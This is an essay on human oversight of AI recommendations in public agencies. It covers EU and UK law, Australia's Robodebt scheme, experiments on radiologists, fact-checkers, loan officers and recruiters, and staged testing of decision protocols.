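The risk of blame can also discourage officers from overruling the AI. An officer who overrules it leaves written reasons that a supervisor can criticise, while one who follows a bad recommendation can point to the AI. Because officers explain only their overrides, auditors can study the reasons for every bad override but not for cases of over-reliance.

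The push towards agreement with the AI does not always lower accuracy. The benefits officer who scored 83 would have scored 85 by always deferring to it. But the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were right in 45 of the 54 cases where they kept their own diagnosis, so always deferring would have led to 36 fewer correct diagnoses. An agency that wants staff to defer more on certain cases should use such counts to decide this, rather than leave it to the design of a form.

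For the officer's 100 cases, the main options compare as follows.

| When the officer must give reasons | Reasons per 100 cases | Which choice the rule makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Only when overruling the AI | 14 | Following the AI |
| Always | 100 | Neither |
| Whenever the first answer differs from the AI's, whatever the final decision | 25 | Neither |
| On a random tenth of cases, chosen before the officer decides | 10 | Neither |
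| Never | 0 | Neither |

Under the third rule, officers explain every disagreement but do only a quarter of the writing. This works only if they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. If they see the AI's answer first, the random tenth is an alternative that takes little work. Requiring reasons for every refusal encourages officers to pay, whatever the AI recommends, which suits an agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments.

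These comparisons rest on reasoning about incentives. Ben Green of the University of Michigan discusses written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and treats both as practices researchers still need to evaluate.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can overrule them. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of this human-oversight rule, which requires suppliers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

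Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch. An officer could have all the powers in Article 14 and still approve each recommendation after ten seconds without using any of them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex III also covers decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An agency with an older system should also check the transitional rules, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists systems used by public authorities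 separately.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

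An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A benefits agency whose officers refuse almost everyone with a high score could face the same argument.

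The UK replaced Article 22 with new rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human has "meaningful" involvement in it. Organisations may make most significant decisions this way if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records.

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. If an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not bind the state agencies that run the food-stamp programme.

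The scope of California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone depends on what "alone" means. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions offer a useful test. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Agencies anywhere could adopt this test, which excludes reviewers who see only a score and those who need permission to disagree with it.

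### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these laws presume that people can do the oversight asked of them. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people mostly cannot, because they defer to wrong advice, overrule good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. As a result, Green argues, the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the human who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who bought or approved the system.

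Working conditions make oversight harder. Overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to a source quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case.

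One reply is that people sometimes correct AI well, as the orthopaedists did, and as the fact-checkers did on statements about which the AI was uncertain. These cases weaken the claim that people can never oversee AI. But the same fact-checkers did worse than the AI on statements where it was confident, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

Defenders of oversight can also say that it has purposes other than accuracy. An officer can listen to a claimant, ask for a missing document or halt a system that has plainly gone wrong. These are good reasons to employ officers, but an officer with four minutes per file and no power to delay a decision can do none of these things. The agency has to give officers the time and authority to do them.

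Another objection is that dropping the duty of human oversight could leave people unprotected if institutional oversight is never established or does not work. This seems to be the strongest objection, and the Robodebt scheme described below supports it. It is a reason to keep human oversight as a legal minimum, but not to accept that oversight as proof that a system is safe.

An agency can calculate whether oversight improves accuracy. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that overseers correct, and s the share of its right answers that they spoil. The change in accuracy is:

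(1 − p) × r − p × s

The benefits officer corrected 6 of the AI's 15 errors (r = 40%) but changed 8 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones (s = 9.4%), which lowered accuracy by two percentage points. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and the officer still corrected 40% of its errors, oversight would help only if the officer changed fewer than about 2.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Overseers therefore have to meet a much stricter standard as the AI improves.

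The agency needs these figures from its own staff at their normal workload, with separate figures for the groups of claimants most at risk. It should also know how often officers obtain new evidence before deciding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which require fewer resources but may miss whether oversight works. For example, a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists without showing whether anyone would press it in time.

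### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid benefits. It used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it shows what can happen when an agency removes a human check and other safeguards fail too. Most of the details below come from the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

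The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Officers then reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, asked the employer for more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

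Robodebt removed this investigation. The system sent recipients the employer's figure with instructions to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not respond, could not disprove the figure or confirmed it, the system usually divided the income evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer gave, often the whole year. It then claimed back any benefit that the averaged income would have ruled out.

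Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The resulting debt would be A$2,600, plus a possible 10% penalty, even though the person had received the correct benefits.

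The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that no new legislation was necessary.

The department knew that many people would not respond. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

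### How the errors came out

Journalists and welfare groups reported wrong debts within months of the full launch. The Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, but officials gave him a false account of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied. He reported, with considerable input from the department's staff, that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then used his report to defend the scheme.

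Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaging had produced an accurate debt, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The department corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them.

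*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key 2017 ruling. She told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, but assigning one person to read the important ones would have been more useful.

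Two court cases forced a change in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and the government stopped relying on it. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations included a clear route to review automated decisions, plain explanations of how they work, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

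Robodebt partly supports Green's argument. The fault was in the method, so an officer who merely checked the system's arithmetic would have found it correct and approved an unlawful debt. But the old investigation, in which an officer could obtain pay records, would have caught many of the errors, so removing it did great harm. Institutional oversight can fail too. Cabinet approved the scheme and the Ombudsman examined it, but both depended on what officials told them. Green's public review would therefore need independent access to the legal advice, the rules and the results of past cases.

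### Who answers, and who can appeal

Blaming an officer for a faulty model does not protect the next claimant from the same fault. The agency should name one official who approves the model, its thresholds and the workload, and who must respond when a fault recurs. The supplier's contract should require it to help investigate errors and to report changes to the model. Officers should answer for carelessness and dishonesty whether they followed the AI or overruled it, and an officer who decides wrongly without reading the file should face the same consequences in either case.

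Personal liability for Robodebt came late and was limited in scope. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two for prosecution, partly because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The investigation covered only specific events, so it does not settle who was to blame for the whole scheme, but it suggests that an agency should record who approved what, and on whose advice, as it makes the decision.

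Claimants need to know that the agency used a system in making the decision, which facts counted against them and how to challenge those facts. They should not have to reconstruct a calculation the agency never explained, as Robodebt's recipients had to. The agency should also suspend recovery of a debt while someone disputes it. The Royal Commission recommended this except where the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

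The person hearing an appeal must be able to replace the decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that in some newer Australian programmes, a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, an appeal against a fault in the system returns the case to the same faulty system.

Appeals also cannot identify every victim. If a faulty rule wrongs 1,000 claimants, 5% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 40 cases and leaves 960 wrong. It should therefore send the reasons for each successful appeal to the official responsible for the model, who must look for similar cases and reopen them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, argues that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural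 sources of such harm.

### Committees and layers of review

Robodebt's reviewers were less independent than they appeared, because much of their information came from the same officials. Committee members who all consult one AI have a similar problem, so they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Suppose three members vote on each case. Alone, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. They then get an AI that is right 85% of the time and errs independently of them. Any member who sees its answer copies it in half of the cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise votes as before. The table shows the results.

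| Arrangement | Majority right | All three votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| All three members see the AI's answer | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Only one member sees it | 90.4% | 0.7% |
| Two members vote without seeing it, and the AI has the third vote | 91.2% | 0.6% |

When all three see the AI's answer, each member's accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%, but the committee's accuracy falls. The AI's errors now sway several votes at once, so the majority corrects fewer of them. Unanimous mistakes become four times as common, which is particularly harmful if the agency skips further review after a unanimous vote. An evaluation that tested members one at a time would show only the improvement.

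The result depends on how much members rely on the AI. If they copied it in only a fifth of cases, the committee would be right 89.7% of the time, about the same as without AI. Members who could tell when the AI was right would do better. But a real committee would gain less from independent votes than the table suggests, because its members make some of the same mistakes even without AI.

The simplest safeguard is for each member to record a vote before seeing the AI's answer or hearing from colleagues. The chair can then reveal the answer and ask what evidence explains any difference between it and the votes. Giving each member a different AI helps only if the systems make different mistakes.

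Reviewers in a chain need similar separation from one another. If a caseworker and a supervisor each catch 40% of the AI's errors, together they catch 64% when their reviews are independent, but only 40% when the supervisor misses everything the caseworker missed. The supervisor is more likely to miss the same errors after seeing both the AI's recommendation and the caseworker's approval.

Article 14 requires a double check only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Article 14 does not specify what "separately" means in practice. An organisation that wants the second check to be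 independent should have each person compare the images without knowing the other's conclusion or the system's confidence score.

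## Why experimental findings may not hold in an institution

Most of the evidence for these protocols comes from settings unlike the offices that would use them. Doctors have already had this problem with software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. A meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials found that doctors detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they did not. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that a Stanford unit tried one such system for three months and did not keep it. The unit's detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it.

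Without the software, Stanford's doctors found more adenomas than the average control group in the trials, so it may have had less to add. The Stanford comparison was also retrospective and came from a single unit, so it does not refute the trials. But a hospital that read only the trials would have expected an eight-point gain.

### Comparing the study with the office

Before relying on a finding, an agency should write down why it probably occurred, then compare the study with its own office on the eight points below. A difference matters if it would remove or reverse the cause. The table applies this to two findings: quiz players got better within an afternoon at choosing between AI answers, and fact-checking was most accurate when the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

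| | Quiz tournament | Fact-checking experiment | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Teams of experienced players | Amateurs | Trained officers |
| What each party knows | People and AIs get the same clues | People can search the web, the AI cannot | Officers can ring the claimant |
| Mix of cases | Questions chosen to expose weaknesses | Statements based on Wikipedia | Mostly ordinary requests |
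| Cost of each error | Equal on bonus questions | Equal | Higher for wrongful refusals |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Seconds | Months, or never |
| Incentives | Winning | 35 cents per right answer | Workload targets, fear of blame |
| Duration | About two hours | 30 or 40 statements | Years |
| AI model | Several from 2024 and early 2025 | GPT-4o | Whatever the supplier provides |

If the quiz players really learned when to trust the AI, it was probably because they got quick feedback. Benefits officers don't get quick feedback, so the tournament gives no reason to expect them to learn this on their own, unless the agency supplies feedback from closed cases.

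The fact-checking result has a different cause. People introduced errors where the AI would usually have been right, and improved on its answers where its confidence was low. Both can happen in a benefits office, and slow feedback might make the introduced errors more common. Sending each case to whoever handles it better should therefore still work, but the cut-offs will differ, because officers can find out more than the fact-checkers could and wrongful refusals do more harm than fact-checking errors.

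### Radiologists and fact-checkers

The same behavior can also have different causes in different experiments. Fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight because they overrated their own information, while radiologists did so because they underrated the AI's.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Since no definitive test exists for most of the conditions involved, the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

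The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The probabilities improved their answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

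Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why its uncertain predictions did harm. The radiologists also treated the AI's probability as separate evidence, although both had read the same image. The paper describes a person's final estimate with this equation:

final log odds = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the person's own evidence)

Someone who correctly weighs the AI's evidence and their own has b = d = 1, provided that the AI's evidence includes only what they didn't already have. The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was lower. They also double-counted evidence they already had.

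Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. After studying one patient's X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance of the condition at 10%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If the AI has picked up nothing that the radiologist missed, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 10%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence at full weight (b = 1) moves to 23%, and one who gives it half weight (b = 0.5) moves to 15%. If radiologists order more tests when their estimate is above 20%, only the first orders a needless test. Training radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore do harm unless they also learn to allow for evidence they share with the AI.

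Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, reports Moehring's explanation that the radiologists differed from the fact-checkers because they judge X-rays all the time and gradually learn how reliable their own impressions are. This is plausible, but the tasks and AI systems also differed, so the experiments cannot confirm it. Benefits officers might resemble the fact-checkers more than their experience suggests, because they judge many files but seldom learn how the cases turned out.

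Despite the different causes, the two experiments support similar protocols. In both, most cases should go to either the person or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's uncertain predictions harmed the radiologists and barely helped the fact-checkers, so an agency would have done reasonably well in either setting by automating the cases where the AI was confident and hiding its output on the rest. Moehring also suggests training AI systems to focus on evidence that people are not already using, which would reduce double-counting.

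### What only the person knows

In fact-checking, showing the AI's exact probability worked best for the statements that people decided. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that a cruder signal worked better for 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. They approved or denied simplified versions of real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the AI's probability of repayment, and others saw only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

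The specialists with the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability, and decided about 7% faster. They were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

Showing people less information can help when they misjudge borderline cases. If approving a loan that defaults is as bad as refusing one that would be repaid, a loan with a 55% chance of repayment should be approved, but a slightly pessimistic specialist who sees that figure may refuse it. If the AI reports only that the chance is above 50%, the specialist can't tell this loan from others at 95% and approves them all.

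This worked because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI lacked. Suppose instead that an officer learns something, such as the loss of a job, that cuts an applicant's odds of repayment to a quarter of what they were. An applicant whom the AI rates at 55% then has a 23% chance of repaying, and one rated at 95% has an 83% chance. An officer who sees the exact figures refuses the first and approves the second. If the officer sees only "above 50%", and half of such applicants are at 55% and half at 95%, the officer's estimate for either applicant drops from 75% to 43%, and the officer wrongly refuses the stronger one.

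In their fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues note that where people know nothing the AI doesn't, automation would outperform any way of showing them the AI's output. The loan results support this. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible use of the information, leaving the specialists about 6 points short. A two-way recommendation is therefore most useful where the law requires a person to decide and that person has only the AI's data. Its threshold should also reflect how serious each kind of error is, so a benefits agency would need a threshold well above 50% for recommending refusal.

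The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the fact-checkers who had to decide every case did as well with three signals as with exact probabilities. An agency that doesn't know how much its officers can add could start with three signals.

Private knowledge also changes the effect of showing people an AI's reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and saw either no AI reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust in the AI but reduced their use of what only they knew. The participants in Marusich and colleagues' study of explanations had no such knowledge, so the hiring experiment is the closer match for an agency whose officers interview claimants.

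### Whether a better AI makes people careless

The studies so far suggest that people often rely on AI too little. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a very good AI can make people rely on it too much. In the paper's model, people can always find the right answer by making an effort, but they do so only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose a recruiter checks whenever the risk of an error is above 20%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. With one that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks nothing and gets 15% wrong.

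To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick the candidates with the best mathematical ability, which an OECD survey had measured. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate, or almost always right. The recruiters knew which AI they had and practised with feedback on 12 applications before the 32 that counted.

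| | No AI | AI with 75% accuracy | AI with 85% accuracy | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weakest AI spent much more time on each application than the others. But their accuracy was only a point higher than that of recruiters with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance. A measure that also counted recruiters' confidence showed a clearer advantage for the weaker AI, though the result was on the border of statistical significance.

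Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74%. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI were right only 85% of the time, so they lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Collins also notes that one of the two imperfect AIs was described as having made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", which may have affected how much effort recruiters made.

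The model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer also did not hold in the experiment, because recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time. The study is therefore a poor reason to buy a weaker system. Its finding about time is more convincing, and matters most where people could catch the AI's mistakes by looking more closely.

Breast screening may be such a case. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation study in which radiologists also followed wrong advice.

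This is compatible with the chest X-ray study because the 32-point drop applies only to cancers that the AI missed. If the AI missed one cancer in ten, the drop would be about 3 points across all cancers, and the AI's correct suggestions might make up for it. Radiologists can therefore follow many wrong suggestions and still give the AI too little weight on average. An agency should check how often the AI was wrong in a study before applying the study's error rate to its own cases.

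People may also try less hard with an AI partner because they mistrust it, an idea Dell'Acqua supports by citing a videogame experiment. A manager who sees staff working faster therefore cannot tell whether they trust the AI too much or too little.

The HBS AI Institute has presented the recruiter study as relevant to AI agents that write code and manage inboxes. That is a large extrapolation from the eight points, because the recruiters judged one recommendation at a time from a system whose accuracy they knew. Someone supervising an agent has to check many linked steps, often without knowing how often they go wrong.

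### Loss of skill over months and years

An hour-long experiment cannot show how staff will work with an AI after a year. They may come to rely on it more. In experiments with lay users for a thesis at the University of Munich, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people were particularly prone to over-rely on the AI when decisions were hard and after they had used it repeatedly. Staff may also get worse at working without the AI.

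Zhou reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), which she calls the first to examine this second risk in colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

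Zhou's main objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. It is unclear whether chance alone determined who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period. The later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference does not explain the drop. But the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. All four centres adopted the software, so no group without it could show whether another change, such as a busy season, had the same effect.

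Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget what they had practised for decades, and Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes travelled less across the image when the software was on. Regular work without AI might soon restore a habit of searching, while a lost skill would require retraining.

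The study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggests that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors in them were already doing worse than usual. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, which is higher than the later rate without AI and lower than the earlier one, although both differences are small enough to be chance. Zhou finds Mori's suggestion hard to support without examining each trial's design. An agency can avoid this doubt by measuring its officers' accuracy before it introduces a system.

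Evidence from other work is less direct. Zhou cites a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. But this finding is about brain activity during the task, not how well people could write afterwards.

An AI system could also leave more of the work to people. Harvard SEAS's *AI recommendations* describes an assistant that chooses whether to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. Developers can train it to maximise either immediate accuracy or users' learning over time. The experiments asked people online to choose exercise for fictitious patients, so they cannot show whether the assistant protects professional skill over years. Still, a benefits agency needs officers who can assess an appeal without the AI's answer, so it has a reason to accept slightly lower accuracy on some cases to give them practice.

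### Replacing the model

A supplier can replace a model much faster than staff can change their habits, and an unchanged protocol can produce worse results with a better model. Suppose an agency automates every case in which the model's reported confidence is at least 90%. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers if the AI decided everything | 850 | 870 |
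| Automated cases | 500 | 900 |
| Right answers among them | 480 | 800 |
| Cases left to staff | 500 | 100 |
| Right answers among them | 400 | 70 |
| Total right answers | 880 | 870 |

The new model gets 20 more cases right on its own, but it is overconfident. It reports at least 90% confidence on 900 cases and is right on only 89% of them. The agency therefore automates too much and makes 10 more mistakes than before. The agency would miss the problem if it compared only the models' overall accuracy.

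Correcting the new model's confidence with closed cases would fix the cut-off, but staff would still act on what they learned about the old model. Officers who know that the old model was weak on self-employed claimants may keep overruling the new one on those claims, even if it handles them well. They may also trust the new model on other claims that the old one handled better.

Findings about how people treat evidence are more likely to survive a change of model than findings about who is more accurate.

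| Finding | What it mainly depends on | Effect of a more accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| People count evidence they share with the AI twice | People | Probably none |
| People spend less time when they think the AI is reliable | People | Probably still less time |
| Written reasons make people follow the AI more | People | Following it does less harm |
| Amateurs overrate their own answers | People and the feedback they get | More right answers to lose by ignoring the AI |
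| Quiz players lost more by ignoring the AIs than by trusting them | The AIs' accuracy | A larger gap |
| People should decide 45% of fact-checking statements | The AI's accuracy | A smaller share, 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Freestyle chess teams could beat computers | The programs' strength | Little or no advantage for the teams |

Even the findings about people may not hold for generative AI. Both of Moehring's experiments used systems that gave a probability, so the researchers could calculate how an ideal person would have used it. As Moehring told Krass, no such benchmark exists for generative AI. That makes it harder to tell whether people who discuss a case with a chatbot are making the same mistakes.

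### Predictions that held up

No study matches an office on all eight points, but that doesn't justify dismissing every experiment, because some predictions have held up in new tests. In fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues' predictions for five policies came within 1.6 percentage points of the results with new participants. Dreyfuss and Hoong derived the 50% threshold from theory and then found that it worked better than 30% or 70%.

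Some differences between a study and ordinary work also do not matter. The radiologists in the experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect. An agency therefore needn't reject the radiology results merely because the participants knew they were in a study.

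But the new fact-checkers did the same task as the first group, with the same AI. Their results support the method of prediction but are weak evidence of how it would work in a benefits office. Agarwal and colleagues mention a test at the US Air Force Academy, where researchers assigned cadets to squadrons in a way that should have raised their performance. It failed because the design did not account for how cadets would form their own groups. Officers may likewise respond to a new protocol in ways the old data could not show. For example, if they know that the AI sends them only doubtful files, they may start suspecting every claimant they see.

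## Testing and monitoring a protocol on real cases

An agency cannot learn from outside experiments how its own officers will respond to a protocol, so it has to test the protocol on its own cases. It can do this in four stages, starting with the ones that cannot harm a claimant.

| Stage | What the agency does | What it can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Runs the AI on closed files | The AI's accuracy where someone knows the right answer | Outcomes that past decisions hid, and how staff will react |
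| Silent running | Runs the AI on new cases and shows nobody the result | Whether the AI works on live data, and how often it disagrees with staff | How staff will react |
| Randomised trial | Uses the protocol for a random share of cases or staff | Whether the protocol changes decisions and errors | Effects that appear after the trial ends, or only under full use |
| Monitoring | Uses the protocol generally and keeps measuring | Whether results have changed since the trial | Whether the protocol still beats the old practice, unless some cases stay outside it |

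### Past cases

Cases that people got wrong are a good place to start testing a protocol. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, studied 429 women in southern Sweden whose breast cancer was diagnosed between screenings. They ran an AI system on each woman's previous mammogram, and two radiologists checked whether it had marked the cancer in the right place. This kind of test can show whether an AI detects what people missed, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark, or how often the AI would flag healthy women, since all 429 had cancer.

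Testing is harder in courts. Researchers at Policy Research checked the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, on 4,570 past cases in Pennington County, South Dakota. Such a check compares the score with what people did before their trial, but nobody can know what a detained person would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe later.

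The missing outcomes can make a score look better or worse than it is. Imagine 100 people with a high score, 50 of whom would offend if released. Judges who talk to them detain 60, including 40 of the 50 who would offend. Only 10 of the 40 people released then offend, so the recorded rate is 25% for a group whose real risk is 50%. Adding more past cases would not help, because their records would have the same gap.

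A court can't test its detention decisions by fully checking a random sample of cases, as a benefits agency can, because no investigation can establish what a detained person would have done if released.

### Silent running

During a silent run, staff work as usual while the AI assesses the same new cases. The agency can find out whether any data fields are often empty or arrive too late, count how many cases the protocol would send to each person, and measure its staff's unaided accuracy.

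Dane County, Wisconsin, included a silent run in its trial of the same bail score. Clerks calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge in only half of them. In the other half, the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The judge could require cash bail, which an arrestee must deposit before release, or accept a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court. The score recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge chose a signature bond, and a signature bond in 89 cases where the judge chose cash bail.

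These counts would have shown the county that the score was harsher than its current practice, though not which was right. The county could see how the 195 people behaved on a signature bond, but not how the 89 would have behaved on one. A silent run can therefore test a score's disagreements with staff only where the score is stricter.

### How randomising the advice solves the problem

A court makes a false negative when it releases someone who then offends, and a false positive when it detains someone who would not have offended. Counted as shares of all cases, the two have a fixed relationship:

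false positives = share detained − share who would offend if released + false negatives

Of the people who would offend if released, the court released some (the false negatives) and rightly detained the rest. The number of people detained unnecessarily is the total detained minus those rightly detained.

Suppose a court detains 30 of 100 people, and 20 of the 100 would offend if released. If it releases 8 of those 20, the other 12 are in detention, so the court has detained 18 people unnecessarily (30 − 20 + 8). The court can count the 30 it detained and the 8 who offended after release, but it cannot find out that 20 of the 100 would have offended if released.

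Now suppose the court shows the judge an AI's advice in a random half of its cases. Apart from chance, random assignment gives both halves the same share of people who would offend if released. With the advice, the judge detains 28 in 100, and 7 of those released offend. That makes 15 unnecessary detentions (28 − 20 + 7), three fewer than before. If the unknown figure were 15 instead of 20, there would be 23 unnecessary detentions without the advice and 20 with it, which is again three fewer. The unknown term cancels:

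change in false positives = change in share detained + change in false negatives

In this example, the advice prevents three unnecessary detentions and one offence per 100 cases. The court learns that errors fell by four, but not whether they fell from 26 or from 31. It can weight the two changes differently if it considers one kind of error worse.

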